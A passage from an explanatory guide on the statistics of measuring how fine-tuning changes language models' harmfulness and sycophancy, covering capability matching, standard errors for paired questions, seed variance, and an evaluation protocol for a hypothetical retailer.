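| SafeLoRA, safest version | 49.7% | 2.5% |
| SafeLoRA, most accurate version | 67.8% | 3.2% |

The safest version loses 19 points of maths accuracy, so it could be giving fewer harmful responses only because it changed less. Comparing the two most accurate versions is more convincing, because they do the task about equally well and SafeLoRA still halves the harmful responses.

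If fine-tuning harms customers by making the model forget things, matching models on capability would hide that harm. The retailer therefore needs the unmatched error rate to know what customers will experience, and the matched rate to work out whether lost capability explains the errors.

The choice of test can also reverse a conclusion. After the maths training, Llama-3.1-8B was less harmful than the original on one set of requests and more harmful on another. Between the first and fifth epochs of training Llama-3.2-1B on Alpaca, harmful content fell according to one grader, while compliance with the requests rose according to another. Both results could be correct, because a model can comply with a request without producing anything dangerous. Results on bias or sycophancy that come from a single benchmark could have the same problem.

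### Chance: would the result survive another run?

Now return to the retailer's error rates of 10% and 14%. If each came from a separate set of 500 questions, the standard error of the difference would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.10 \times 0.90}{500} + \frac{0.14 \times 0.86}{500}} \approx 0.0205$$

The difference is four percentage points, or just under two standard errors, which is borderline evidence.

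Asking both models the same questions gives more information. Suppose 40 questions defeat both models, 30 defeat only the fine-tuned one, and 10 defeat only the original. The error rates are still 10% and 14%, but only the 40 questions on which the models differ contribute to the uncertainty:

$$\frac{1}{500}\sqrt{30 + 10 - \frac{(30-10)^2}{500}} \approx 0.0125$$

The same difference is now about 3.2 standard errors.

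Repeated versions of a question don't count as new questions. De Marez and colleagues had 28,704 paired observations from only 87 questions, so they resampled whole questions to calculate their margins of error. With this method, the seven-point drop in flips was clear, with a 95% interval from 5.2 to 8.9 points. The drop was no longer reliable when they treated the 23 pairs of models as the sample.

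Scores depend on the random seed used in fine-tuning as well as on the choice of questions. The seed sets the order of the examples and the starting values of the LoRA matrices. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* measured the seed's effect by training each combination of two models and two datasets with five seeds. After four epochs on Dolly, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model complied with 73% of harmful requests under one seed and 82% under another. Some of that variation came from sampling the responses, since repeated tests of a single model also gave different scores. The scores of fine-tuned models generally varied more than those of the originals.

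Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained models to reason in Greek and spent weeks interpreting differences between datasets before they retrained one model with only the seed changed. Three runs scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%, a range larger than every effect they had been interpreting. The lowest-scoring run also left out the requested answer line 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% for the others, so chance can affect format as well.

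If scores vary between runs with standard deviation $\sigma$, the number of runs needed on each side to detect a difference $\Delta$ is roughly

$$n \approx 2\left(\frac{(1.96 + 1.28)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

This gives a 90% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimated $\sigma$ at 4.4 points, so they would have needed about 11 runs per side to detect their largest effect and 40 to detect one of 3.2 points. Their estimate of $\sigma$ is rough because it comes from three runs, but it shows why a single run isn't enough to establish a small difference.

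Suppose the retailer's error rate has a standard deviation of 2 points between runs, and that it compares one fine-tuned model at 14% with one control fine-tune at 10%. The standard error of the difference grows from 1.25 to $\sqrt{1.25^2 + 2^2 + 2^2} \approx 3.1$ points, so the 4-point difference falls from 3.2 standard errors to 1.3. With five runs of each, the same difference would be about 2.2 standard errors. Adding more questions would reduce only the 1.25 term.

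Most of the studies described so far trained each model once. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), a study of cognitive biases, instead used three random seeds to measure how much chance alone changes behavioural scores. Small differences from single runs deserve little weight, but a pattern that recurs in several models is harder to attribute to chance.

Testing many properties also makes it more likely that at least one will appear to shift by chance. If fine-tuning changed nothing, ten independent tests at the 5% level would still produce at least one false alarm 40% of the time.

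### A protocol

The retailer could put these checks together as follows.

1. **Decide the rules first.** Before training, write down which properties to test, which results would count as a shift, and how to treat unreadable answers.
2. **Train a control.** To test the effect of the archive, have the original model answer the same customer messages and fine-tune a copy on those answers. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* did this with Dolly and Alpaca, and the copies became much less harmful than models trained on the datasets' own answers. To test one feature, change only that feature, as the cold-style and known-facts-only controls did.
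3. **Use several seeds.** Train both the model and the control at least three times, preferably five, and report every run.
4. **Match task performance.** When comparing two ways of training, such as with and without warm rewriting, choose versions that draft support replies equally well. Report the unmatched results too.
5. **Pair the questions.** Give every model the same questions in a plain version, a version with a customer's false claim, and a version with a neutral follow-up message. Comparing the first two separates sycophancy from plain error, as in the warmth study. If the model's probabilities are available, measure the gap and the push.
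6. **Test in two formats.** Ask for a letter in one and a normal reply in the other, with the correct chat template in both. A shift that appears in only one format may be a change in how the model answers.
7. **Count invalid answers.** Report them in a separate column, as with the "unknown" answers in the BBQ example, and check whether the conclusion survives all three ways of treating them.
8. **Check the grader by hand.** Have staff mark the answers without knowing which model wrote them. They should start with the questions on which the grader reports different results for the two models, because those decide the outcome. In the example above, that means 40 questions and 80 answers. A random sample of the rest would show whether the grader makes more mistakes on one model's answers than on the other's.
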